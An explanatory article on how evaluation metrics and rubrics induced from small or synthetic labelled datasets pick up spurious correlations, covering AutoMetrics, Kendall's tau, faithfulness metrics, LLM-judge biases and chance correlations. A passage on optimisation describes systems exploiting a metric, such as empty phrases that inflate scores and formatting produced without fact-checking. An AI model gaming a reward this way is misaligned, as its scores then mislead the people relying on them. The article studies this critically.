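# Spurious Correlations in Evaluation Metrics Learned from Small Synthetic Datasets

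## How an evaluation metric is learned from a few dozen examples

An evaluation metric is a procedure for scoring an AI system's output, and the score is supposed to reflect the output's quality. Engineers used to write these procedures by hand. Increasingly, a language model writes them from a small set of outputs that people have marked as good or bad, a process called metric induction. Its characteristic fault is that a metric can match those marks because it depends on how the examples were made (which requests they contain, which model wrote them, which template shaped the wording) and still be a poor guide to quality anywhere else. Statisticians call such a match a spurious correlation. Ordinary construction steps introduce it, and most of them look sensible on their own.

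### Tasks without a check

A program can grade some AI outputs, for example by running generated code or comparing a numerical answer with the correct one. Programs can also grade some tasks done by agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers, the agent succeeds if a program finds that the customer database at the end of the conversation matches the expected one.

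Outside a benchmark, that program is usually missing. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that checking a live agent could mean actually issuing a refund or placing an order, which nobody should do just to grade it. Many of the things people ask language models to write, such as travel itineraries, clinical notes and product descriptions, also have no single right answer to compare with. Google Cloud's documentation for its evaluation service lists writing quality, safety and instruction following as often hard to evaluate with deterministic algorithms.

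People can judge a system's outputs, but doing so is expensive. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 separate criteria for 5,000 dialogues. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this kind of cost as the direct motive for automating the work. Most teams don't have comparable data. According to *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they usually have a prototype and a little feedback, in the form of thumbs up or thumbs down without explanation. Reward models, an older approach in which a network learns to predict human ratings directly, typically need thousands of labels. A label here is the reference judgment attached to one output, whether from a person or a program.

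### Judges, criteria and rubrics

A team can usually get evaluations cheaply from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an AI system's output. *RubriX* (2026), a paper on making such judges faster, calls them the default evaluator for open-ended text.

A criterion names one quality for the judge to look for, such as accuracy about a shop's returns policy. A rubric adds a description of what earns each score, typically from 1 to 5. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) has an example that shows how much the wording matters. A shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer the limit is 60. A judge told to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may well give the reply a high score because it reads smoothly. A stricter rubric (these levels are only an illustration) might reserve a 1 for any reply that contradicts the written policy,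 a 3 for one that gives the right period but leaves out the conditions, and a 5 for one that gives both. With the stricter rubric, the same model would give the same reply a lower score.

For an agent, the judge reads a trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt at a task, including messages, tool calls, results and the final answer. A task is one problem, such as a single customer's request, and a rollout is one run of the agent on that task. Eight rollouts on the same request produce eight trajectories but cover only one task, which is easy to overlook when counting trajectories.

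### The four steps of AutoMetrics

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone don't show what users care about, so someone still has to work that out and write the rubric. AutoMetrics, developed at Stanford University and American Express, uses a language model for this too.

The system first generates candidate metrics. It shows a language model some high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and asks for "axes of variation" that could explain the difference. By default, it turns ten of these axes into single-criterion judges, each of which gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Five more candidates are rubrics, for which the model also writes out what each score should mean. The last two candidates, which bring the total to 17, use the labels more directly. One is a judge whose prompt contains a sample of labelled examples; the system tries five random samples and keeps the sample that produces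 scores closest to the human labels. The other is a judge whose prompt an optimiser has rewritten using the same data.

The second step, retrieval, adds older metrics to the generated candidates. Ryan and colleagues collected 48 of them from the research literature, ranging from word-overlap measures for machine translation to large reward models, and documented each on a standard page. A retrieval model and then a language model search those pages and narrow the combined pool of generated and older metrics to at most 30. When the user supplies fewer than 80 training examples, the system leaves out the older metrics by default, because its designers suspect that on small sets older metrics tend to match the labels by luck.

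The system then runs every remaining candidate on the training outputs and fits a regression, a formula that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the candidates' scores. It uses partial least squares, which can handle many overlapping candidates and few labels. The system keeps the five candidates with the largest weights and refits the formula on them. It then drops any generated metric whose weight is negative, on the reasoning that a higher score for a good quality should not predict a worse label.

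AutoMetrics finishes by writing a report that lists each metric's description and weight, the overall correlation with human judgment, and a warning if that correlation is not statistically significant. For a set of 100 product descriptions rated thumbs up or down, one run ended with criteria for formatting, the strength of the call to action, the use of customer reviews and leaving out the product's weaknesses, plus a judge that works from examples. Most of the metrics AutoMetrics recommends are newly generated (103 of 125 across 25 runs with one model). A user can read the list and object to it, which is much of its appeal over a reward model that returns only a number.

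### Measuring agreement with the labels

To test whether a metric works, Ryan and colleagues compare its rankings with people's rankings. They use Kendall's tau, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well two rankings agree, pair by pair.

| Travel plan | Human rating | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 3.1 |
| C | 3 | 3.8 |
| D | 1 | 2.0 |

Four plans make six pairs. People and metric put five of the pairs in the same order and disagree about B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings hover around 0. Now let the metric give plan D a 4.9 instead of a 2.0. Four pairs disagree, and tau falls to (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33. One score did that. (Real labels contain ties, for which the usual versions of tau make an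 adjustment.)

Tau values are modest in practice. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as judge, AutoMetrics reached between 0.15 and 0.38 on five kinds of task, ahead of every alternative in the comparison, though only narrowly on some tasks. Its tau for sentence simplification was 0.316, which means, if ties are ignored, that the metric and people ordered about two in three pairs the same way. Tau compares only the two orderings, so it doesn't reflect why the metric put plan A first.

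The number also depends on which outputs go into it. A metric will nearly always agree to some extent with the labels used to build it, so researchers divide their data into three parts. The model writes its criteria from the training data, and the regression fits its weights to the same data. Researchers use validation (or development) data to make choices, such as whether to keep five metrics or ten. They set the test data aside until every choice is final. Ryan and colleagues made their design decisions on development sets only. Quinn and colleagues, who work with agent trajectories, also made sure that no task appears in more than one part. This precaution matters when many examples come from only a few sources, which is often the case with synthetic data.

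### Where the examples come from

Synthetic data are outputs, trajectories or labels produced by models or programs rather than collected from real use. They are attractive because real examples are scarce.

A team can ask a model for extra outputs, including deliberately bad ones. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), one model writes weak answers that a draft rubric may overlook, a second model looks for the defects, and the pipeline turns those defects into new criteria.

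With agents, it is easier to collect more examples by running the same tasks repeatedly. Ryan and colleagues wanted a metric for the airline part of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks. They set 25 aside for evaluation and ran an agent eight times on each of the others, changing the model's randomness setting slightly each time. This produced 200 trajectories from 25 customer requests. Quinn and colleagues likewise drew 173 labelled trajectories from 220 rollouts on τ-bench.

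Labels can also come from a machine. In the airline experiment, the benchmark's own database check supplied them, in place of the human opinions that a user of AutoMetrics would normally have. Tkachenko and colleagues instead collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model (GPT-6 and GPT-4 are their examples) and treat the stronger model's answers as the better ones. If the weaker model's answers pass a criterion clearly more often than the stronger model's, the pipeline deletes that criterion. This decision is based on only eight answers per prompt, five from the stronger model and three from the weaker. They concede that a weaker model occasionally writes the better answer, but rely on a wide gap between the two models to make this unlikely.

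### Other methods, and how far they have spread

*AutoLibra*, by Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), starts from written comments on agent trajectories rather than from scores. A language model ties the comments to particular behaviours and then clusters them into metrics. About 80 trajectories with one comment each were enough in their experiments, which works out to less than seven hours of human work at under five minutes per comment. Quinn and colleagues keep the judge fixed and evolve the text of its rubric to try to bring its verdicts closer to the true outcomes. Roy and colleagues use pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differ, and later stages merge the thousands of results into a short list. *OpenRubrics* (2026) also contrasts preferred with rejected answers. All these methods have a language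 model look at a limited set of examples and propose reasons for the verdicts on them, though other methods derive criteria from the task description alone.

Machine-written rubrics are now used in both evaluation and training. Google Cloud's evaluation service recommends "adaptive rubrics", which are pass-or-fail tests that a model writes afresh for each prompt. In training, rubrics supply rewards where no program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in medicine and science this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and report a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with judges that give a direct overall rating. *RubricHub* (2026) offers about 110,000 generated rubrics and uses them first to filter training examples and then as reward signals. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on their rubrics, and it performed 4.5% better on HealthBench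 than when trained on rubrics from the best rival generator. It is harder to establish how many of the rubrics now in use are based on a few dozen labels, as those of AutoMetrics are.

Using a metric as a reward is more demanding than using it to report performance, because the system under training moves towards whatever the metric measures. Ryan and colleagues used their airline metric as the target for an automatic prompt optimiser, and the agent's success rate on the 25 held-out tasks rose from 60% to 72%. With the true database check as the target, the rate reached 68%, and the margins of error overlap. So the metric captured some real information about good service.

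The largest weight in that metric went to a rubric on membership benefits, which checks whether the agent applied the baggage, insurance and compensation rules for the customer's tier. Agents that get these rules right may simply serve customers better. But the 200 trajectories came from only 25 requests, each run eight times, and the agent may usually have completed the ones that involve membership. Either explanation could produce the same tau, so agreement with the labels doesn't show whether the metric recognises good work or only these examples. Ryan and colleagues thought metrics learned from so few tasks would likely begin to "learn things about the data itself", but they did not test this.

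## What makes a correlation in a metric spurious

The airline metric's match with its labels could reflect good service or just the particular requests in the data. The two explanations predict different results on other examples. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) uses that difference to define a spurious correlation.

### A definition that needs two sets of data

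Their subject is the reference-free metric, which scores an output without comparing it with a model answer written by a person. LLM judges usually work this way. Call the input x, the output y, the metric's score F(x, y) and the human score H(x, y). Researchers normally validate F by drawing examples from some evaluation distribution, p_eval, and calculating how well F correlates with H. (A distribution here is a population of examples, including how often each sort turns up.)

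How well a metric agrees with people depends heavily on what p_eval contains. Durmus and colleagues imagine a dialogue evaluation set in which every reply is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. On this set, a simple grammar checker would agree with people extremely well, even though it ignores what the other speaker asked.

Grammar is then a spurious correlate: an attribute S(x, y) that correlates with H under p_eval but not under a carefully constructed test distribution, p_test. A metric F is spuriously correlated with S if two things are true:

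1. F and H correlate highly under p_eval but not under p_test.
2. F still correlates with S under p_test.

For the grammar checker, p_test could consist of chatbot replies in which small grammatical errors are unrelated to helpfulness. The checker's scores would still correlate with grammar but no longer with the human ratings. The second requirement is easy to skip, but it matters because a metric can also stop matching human ratings when the new outputs are in a language its judge handles poorly, which would not implicate grammar. To show that a metric relies on S, researchers have to name S and find data in which S does not track quality.

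In statistics, by contrast, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, which happens when it arises by chance or when a third variable drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights, which both depend on the moon's phase. Holding back the tide wouldn't darken the sky, but the brightness of the night is still a fair predictor of the tide. By Durmus and colleagues' definition, this correlation is harmless as long as it also holds under p_test. Their definition concerns prediction, so a metric can be free of spurious correlations in their sense without measuring any cause of quality.

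### Faithful summaries and copied text

The metrics in the 2022 study are small trained classifiers that predate today's LLM judges, so its numbers are out of date. The study is still the clearest worked example of metrics relying on spurious correlations. Its main experiment concerns faithfulness, meaning whether a summary contains only what the source article supports. One metric, FactCC, is a language model trained to predict whether an article supports a summary. Its training data consisted of synthetic pairs of articles and summaries, which a program produced by altering sentences from the articles. The other metric, DAE, evaluates each grammatical link between a summary's words separately.

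Durmus and colleagues compared both with two unlearned measures. Coverage is the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the article. Density is the average length of the passages that the summary copies from it. Copying is a reasonable clue to faithfulness, since a system that copies whole sentences has little opportunity to misreport them. But density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

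On news summaries from 16 systems, the scores of both trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with density, a measure of copied text, than with human ratings. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the human ratings, while DAE had correlations of 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

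Metrics for dialogue had a similar problem. The simple measures were a reply's length and its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. On PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, the best trained metric correlated at 0.496 with human scores and 0.506 with length. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity beat all three trained metrics. In another test, of whether replies stick to a supplied Wikipedia passage, coverage and density each beat both trained metrics, one of which, like FactCC, had been trained on automatically altered examples.

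Developers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so Durmus and colleagues also counted how often each metric ranked a pair of summarisation systems in the same order as people did. They then repeated the count using only systems with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, which they call abstractive and faithful. These systems reword the article without distorting it, and they included most of the best summarisers of the time.

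| Metric | Correct, all pairs of systems | Correct, pairs within the abstractive, faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 80.39% | 37.88% |
| FactCC | 78.87% | 38.26% |
| Density | 81.01% | 40.45% |
| Coverage | 56.54% | 26.60% |
| FactCC rebuilt on the Electra model | 77.85% | 27.70% |
| The same, with adversarial training against density | 85.27% | 59.20% |

DAE goes from ranking four pairs in five correctly to ranking fewer than half correctly. Some loss is unavoidable because the systems in the group are close in quality, which makes them hard for any imperfect metric to separate. But closeness alone should pull accuracy towards 50%, and DAE and FactCC both land near density's 40%. That is the result we would expect if their scores tracked copied text in a group where copying no longer indicates faithfulness.

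The evidence still has gaps. Sixteen systems make only 120 pairs, and the group contains fewer. The correlations with density also come from the whole collection of summaries, whereas the definition concerns whether a metric still follows S on the test data. Durmus and colleagues therefore say only that the metrics "may be relying" on such features.

They also tried to use adversarial training to stop the metric from relying on density. Their model has an encoder, which turns the article and summary into an internal representation, and two predictors that read this representation, one for faithfulness and one for density. Ordinary training would adjust the encoder to help both predictors. Adversarial training reverses the signal from the density predictor before it reaches the encoder, so each update makes density harder to recover. The strength of the reversed signal rises gradually from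 0 to 1.

The resulting metric's correlation with density was 0.28, and it outperformed every other metric in the table on both counts. Comparing it with the rebuilt FactCC isolates the adversary's effect, because the two models otherwise share the same training data and architecture. The adversary more than doubled accuracy within the difficult group, but only to 59%, which is not far above chance. The method also works only against a feature that has already been identified. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) criticizes later methods on the same grounds, because those that target features named in advance can miss correlates nobody has thought of.

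### What changed with LLM judges

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) studied the same question with newer metrics, including a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini. They first trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. They labeled summaries easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and hard if it was confident and wrong. Every metric they tested did much worse on the hard summaries, and the older metrics dropped the most.

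The prompted model was the most robust of the six. Its scores rose when a person had corrected a factual error and barely changed after harmless rewording. But when the source document contradicted what the model had learned in training, it preferred the unsupported but true summary to the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with a rate of 0.2% for similar failures on ordinary documents. The rate is low, but it shows a new correlate, since the model's judgments of whether a summary matched its source depended partly on what the model had learned in training.

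Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, went back to the 16 systems' summaries and fitted simple predictors of expert ratings to two judges' internal activations. In seven of eight comparisons, these predictors agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. However, summaries by the same 16 systems appear in both the training and the test data, so a predictor could identify the system and assign its usual rating. This could have raised the predictors' agreement with the experts, because system identity accounted for up to 31% of the variance in the ratings.

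Haldar and colleagues give two reasons to discount the possibility that the predictor is recognising systems. First, a predictor that did so should perform about equally well with any criterion's features, but features chosen for a specific criterion did best in all eight cases. Second, surface statistics reached an agreement of only 0.138 at best on fluency, while the weakest predictor built on activations reached 0.42. In 2022, the trivial measure had tied with the trained one on these summaries.

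### Five faults that share a name

Researchers call a correlation "spurious" in at least five situations. The correlations can look identical in a table, but they behave differently on new data, and a fix for one kind may not help with another.

**A chance correlation** arises by luck in one sample and disappears in a fresh one, even if the fresh sample is collected in the same way. Haldar and colleagues shuffled their expert labels, so that no internal feature could have a real connection with them, and reran their selection procedure. It still selected between 2 and 5 features per criterion, compared with 42 to 87 with the real labels. They had 1,280 training summaries, and luck plays a larger part with only a few dozen.

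**An artifact of data generation** persists in new samples produced by the same process. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In data written by crowd workers, negation words predict contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), this correlation is absent from text that people write under more natural conditions.

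*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) deliberately creates an artifact by placing the same opening phrase before 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. Collecting more pairs the same way would only confirm that the phrase predicts preference. In an induced metric, this type of artifact may end up in the wording of a rubric.

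Some criteria are **valid only in a narrow domain**. One criterion that AutoMetrics produced for product descriptions was the strength of the call to action, which is reasonable for marketing copy but would make no sense for clinical notes. *CARMO* (2024), a paper on generating evaluation criteria, gives a subtler example in which bullet points in legal answers may accompany good answers to some questions but be unrelated to quality for new types of question.

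Whole metrics, like single criteria, can work well only in some domains. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) found that metrics trained on human ratings of translations correlated much less with human ratings of biomedical text, and that their correlation dropped more than that of metrics without such training. When a criterion is narrow, it is better to state its domain with the metric than to delete it, because deleting it would make the metric worse in that domain.

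**A bias the judge brings with it** would be there if the team had collected no labels at all. A preference for length is the familiar example, and the evidence on current models conflicts:

- In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), all five LLM judges from 2026 were biased towards wordier answers, although the once notorious preference for an answer's position had almost vanished.
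- The four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, with an average difference of only 13 or 14 words.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias below 0.011 in each of 21 judges on a set of chat questions, and warns against generalising from its single rubric.

Part of the conflict may arise because longer answers are sometimes better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated a preference for length from a preference for quality by testing five judges on expanded answers and on truncated ones. All five usually preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. On the expanded answers, three judges favoured the longer version, one was close to neutral and one leaned towards the shorter version. So a win rate of 74% mixes sound judgment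 with bias, and the direction of the bias varies between models. Human raters also tend to favour longer summaries. If a team's labels and its judge share that preference, a regression will give the judge more weight because of it.

**Exploitation of a metric by an optimised system** differs from all of these because the metric may have been accurate until someone used it as a target. Ramprasad and Wallace appended empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries, and the scores of several specialised metrics rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as they did for a factual correction. They picked the phrases by hand after looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, whereas a system in training finds such phrases by trial and error.

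The statisticians' causal definition matters once a metric is optimised. Suppose careful writers both format their answers neatly and check their facts. Neat formatting will then predict accuracy until an optimiser produces the formatting without the checking. A correlation that comes from a common cause can therefore be good enough for reporting performance but unsafe as a reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* lists length, formatting and stylistic quirks among the attributes that reward models score highly because preferred answers in the training data happened to have them.

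The same feature can be at fault in several ways. Length, for example, can be an artifact of how a team generated its bad examples, it can bias the judge, and an optimised system can learn to inflate it.

### Is every feature spurious somewhere?

The definition's only requirement for p_test is that someone construct it carefully. One could object that, for almost any feature, a determined critic can construct a distribution in which it fails.

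In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as a task in which no simple feature carries information about the label on its own. With two labels, the probability of each must be 0.5 given any one feature. The word "amazing" in a film review usually accompanies praise, but it can be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues conclude that in language understanding every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious.

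They also model how such correlations get into data. A person draws examples from a balanced population and, with probability r, rejects any example that has both the feature and the "wrong" label. Among the collected examples that contain the feature, the share with the expected label is then 1 / (2 − r). For example, suppose 100 reviews contain "amazing", 50 positive and 50 negative, and the collector rejects half of the negative ones. That leaves 50 positive and 25 negative reviews, so the positive share is 1 / (2 − 0.5), or two-thirds. Collecting more reviews this way makes the estimate more precise, but it stays at two-thirds.

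For a word that occurs n times, the test for such a bias compares the observed share p̂ with the unbiased share p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Because the formula includes n, a slight imbalance in a very common word can be stronger evidence than an extreme one in a rare word. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large inference dataset with three labels, correcting for its vocabulary of 28,000 words. Very many words failed the test, and those most strongly tied to the label "neutral" were "for" and "to". Models trained on the data had learned the imbalances. Given a single word as input, one model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly tied words than for the least strongly tied.

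In evaluation, this position would rule out useful criteria. A rule such as "the reply states the correct returns period" is a simple feature, and it too would fail in some conceivable shop. Bell and Wang point out that a model that had to generalise to every possible distribution could not use any correlation, because each one fails in some possible distribution. They reviewed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found that the most common complaint, made in 44% of them, was that the correlation fails to generalise. However, researchers rarely specified the distributions to which it should generalise. Only 4% of the papers relied on a causal definition.

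The metric's intended use should determine p_test, and Gardner and colleagues themselves give an argument for this. They grant that exploiting the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, but the same word in the same data is a distraction if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, a reply to Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein (2022) uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to explain why some correlations deserve more suspicion than others. Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive review, but we can much more easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. The review stays positive if "movie" replaces "pizza", but becomes negative if "greasy" replaces "amazing".

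Correlation alone doesn't reveal this difference. A negation such as "wasn't" can reverse a review's verdict but be uncorrelated with it, if the word appears equally often in good and bad reviews. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. For an induced metric, someone who understands the task has to say which changes to an output should change its score.

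A simple list of forbidden features is not enough to identify spurious correlations, as copied text in summaries shows. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features on which the label partly depends. Density, which measures copying, seems to belong to the second group because copying reduces the opportunity for error. Forcing a metric to ignore such a feature removes useful information. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly warns that balancing a dataset too much throws away meaningful signal.

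Fixing p_test means writing down which tasks the metric will cover, whose outputs it will score, whose judgment it should reproduce and whether any system will train against it. For the airline metric, p_test would naturally cover new requests from customers of the same airline. A team should write this down before it sees the results, because afterwards it can always find some distribution on which its metric looks good.

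### Fitting one test set on purpose

If whether a correlation is spurious depends on how the metric is used, then a metric that works on a single test set may be enough. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch et al., 2024) argues this for machine translation. Researchers in that field compare systems on a few standard test sets that seldom change, so a metric has to work for new systems on those sets, and its performance on other text matters less.

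Their method, Specialist, uses old human ratings in which raters marked each error in a translation with its type and severity. When the metric assesses a new system's translation of a sentence, its prompt contains the ratings that other systems received for translating the same sentence. Finkelstein and colleagues always left out the ratings of the system being assessed. They scored the result by character-level F1, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the characters flagged by the metric overlap with those flagged by the human rater.

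On the 2023 test sets of WMT, the main machine translation conference, Specialist scored 51.59, compared with 33.50 for XCOMET, the best earlier metric of its type. On the 2024 sets, the scores were 35.59 and 16.23. Old ratings from three systems were enough for Specialist to outscore XCOMET. Two controls show that the gain depends on which examples accompany each test sentence. When the researchers shuffled the same examples among the test sentences, the 2023 score fell to 34.65. When every example in a prompt came from one different sentence, with the same rater, the score fell to 27.06.

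Different systems can make the same mistake in the same sentence, so a metric might only be repeating earlier errors. A "Parrot" built to test this flags any earlier error whose exact text recurs in the new translation. It scored 27.59 for English to German and 36.52 for Chinese to English, while Specialist scored 45.71 and 57.47, so Specialist was doing considerably more than repeating old errors.

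The metric had also adapted to individual raters. In the main experiment, the same person had rated both the examples for a sentence and the translation under test. When the prompt instead contained other people's ratings of the same translations, the scores dropped to 30.80 and 38.83, almost exactly the level of the shuffled examples. Human raters agreed with one another at only about 35 and 39 in the same comparison, so there was little room above the shuffled level for any metric judged against a different person. The experiment therefore can't show how much Specialist had learned about the sentences themselves, but it does show that agreement well above the human level reflects one rater's habits. Whether those habits count as spurious again depends on the use, since someone extending one rater's work to new systems would want the metric to reproduce them, while someone measuring translation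 quality would treat them as noise.

Fitting the test set is a sound aim, then, if the set will stay in use, the new systems resemble the rated ones, and nobody cites the scores as evidence about other text. Finkelstein and colleagues partly checked the second condition and found that Specialist beat the shuffled version on every Chinese-to-English system and on all but the weakest English-to-German one. Training a translation system against the metric could break that condition, since the system's outputs could stop resembling the rated ones. The users Ryan and colleagues have in mind are in a different position, because they have fewer than 100 labels from a prototype and want to score whatever it produces next.

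A metric that only recognises its tasks can't tell agents apart, even if the test set never changes. Suppose a team kept the 25 airline requests permanently and used them to compare two agents. If some requests are easy and others hard, a metric whose score depended only on the request could show a high tau across all 200 trajectories and still give both agents the same total. Specialist doesn't have this defect, because it has to find the errors in one particular translation of a sentence whose other translations it has already seen.

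## Chance correlations when there are many candidate metrics and few labels

If the system tries enough candidate metrics on few enough labels, some will match the labels by chance, even if real users supplied the requests, careful people rated the outputs and no template left a trace in the text. Similarly, if you toss a hundred fair coins ten times each, at least one will probably land heads nine times or more, but it is no more likely than the others to land heads on the next toss.

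### How the regression ranks candidates

AutoMetrics arranges the candidates' scores on the training outputs in a table X, with a row for each output and a column for each candidate. It standardises every column, so that each candidate's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The labels form a list y. Partial least squares then looks for a list of weights w, one per candidate, that solves this problem:

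w* = the w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)²

Here Xw is the weighted sum of scores for each output, and the covariance measures how closely that sum rises and falls with the labels. Fixing the length of w stops the weights from growing without limit.

The solution takes two lines. Because every column has a mean of 0, the covariance equals wᵀXᵀy / n, where n is the number of labels. This is the dot product of w with the fixed list Xᵀy, divided by n, and it is largest when w points in the same direction as Xᵀy:

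w* = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

The entry of Xᵀy for candidate j equals n × (standard deviation of y) × rⱼ, where rⱼ is the candidate's Pearson correlation with the labels. The first two factors are the same for every candidate, so the weights are proportional to the correlations. The five candidates with the largest weights, which AutoMetrics keeps, are therefore the five that individually correlate most strongly with the training labels.

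Partial least squares always gives a solution, even when there are more candidate metrics than labels, because, unlike ordinary regression, it doesn't have to separate each candidate's contribution from the others'. But it doesn't filter out candidates that correlate with the labels only by chance. Refitting on the five candidates kept from the first fit doesn't help either, because the solution has the same form and the five keep the same weights relative to one another.

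In one sentence-simplification run that Ryan and colleagues published, the five weights were 1.71, 1.67, 1.66, 1.63 and −1.61, so the strengths of the five correlations differed by at most about 6%. A slightly different set of labels could easily have put other candidates on the list. The negative weight belongs to ParaScoreFree, an older metric for paraphrases. AutoMetrics kept it because it removes only generated metrics for having negative weights, so an older metric can be selected for correlating with the labels in either direction.

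### The best of 19 noise metrics

Co-Gym, a set of travel plans that people rated from 1 to 5, gives AutoMetrics 37 training examples. Of the 48 older metrics in AutoMetrics's collection, 29 need a reference answer, which a travel plan doesn't have, so 19 remain. The figures in the rest of this subsection show how good the best of these 19 would look if all their scores were unrelated to the quality of a plan. They are calculated from standard formulas, and Ryan and colleagues did not report them.

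For a noise metric, with n independent examples and no ties, Kendall's tau averages 0 and has a standard error of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

With 37 labels, the standard error is √(158 / 11,988), or 0.115. As a check, *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) gives a large-sample variance of 4/9, and the square root of that variance divided by 37 is 0.110. The correlation between a single noise metric and the labels will therefore usually fall between −0.23 and 0.23.

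The best of 19 worthless metrics does much better than a single one. If the metrics are independent, the probability that all 19 correlations stay below some level in absolute value is the probability for one metric raised to the 19th power. This probability is one half at about 2.1 standard errors, so half the time the best metric will have a tau of at least 0.24 in absolute value. The mean of the best absolute tau is slightly higher, just under 0.25. The probability that at least one metric passes the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

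| Labels | Standard error of tau | Typical best of 19 noise metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.162 | 0.34 |
| 37 | 0.115 | 0.24 |
| 57 | 0.091 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 640 | 0.026 | 0.06 |

The number of candidate metrics matters less than the number of labels. With 37 labels, going from 19 noise metrics to 30 raises the typical best chance correlation from 0.24 to 0.26, and reaching 0.39 takes a thousand. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. It doesn't depend on the strength of the judge model, so switching to a better judge doesn't solve the problem.

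Real candidates break the assumptions in ways that have opposite effects on the best score that chance will produce. The 19 older metrics include three general reward models and two toxicity classifiers, and related metrics tend to score high or low by chance together, which lowers that best score. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of the largest chance correlation, finds that it depends on how the predictors correlate with one another, and uses it to set a limit that a claimed discovery ought to exceed. Ties raise the best chance score because they increase the standard error. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and a version of tau that adjusts for ties, the standard error for 37 labels rises from 0.115 to 0.138. It would be larger again if several of the 37 examples were rollouts on the same task.

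AutoMetrics also combines the metrics it selects, and a combination of metrics that correlate with the labels by chance fits those labels better than the best single one. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) proposes measuring how well the best subset of predictors can fit an outcome unrelated to all of them. For the 19 noise metrics and 37 labels, a rough calculation gives a Pearson correlation of 0.35 for the best single metric and about 0.5 for the weighted sum of the best five. If the scores and labels are roughly normally distributed, 0.5 corresponds to a tau of about 0.33. The expected tau of that sum on new travel plans is 0.

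### Choosing and assessing a metric with the same labels

A metric that correlates with the labels by chance does little harm if the team checks it on fresh labels before relying on it. If the team uses the same labels to choose the metric and to assess it, the assessment is too favourable. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

The classic demonstration comes from cancer research. Around 2001, several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue samples with almost no errors. They had far more genes to choose from than samples: 2,000 genes for 62 colon samples, and 7,129 genes for 72 leukaemia samples. One common check was leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a rule on all the samples but one, tests it on the remaining sample, and repeats this for every sample. But the researchers had already used all the samples to pick the genes, so the samples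 left out were not unseen data.

In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) repeated the gene selection from scratch in every round of cross-validation. The error rate rose from zero to about 5% for leukaemia and from 6.5% to about 15% for the colon samples. The genes carried real information, and the bias was smaller for leukaemia, where the classes are easier to separate.

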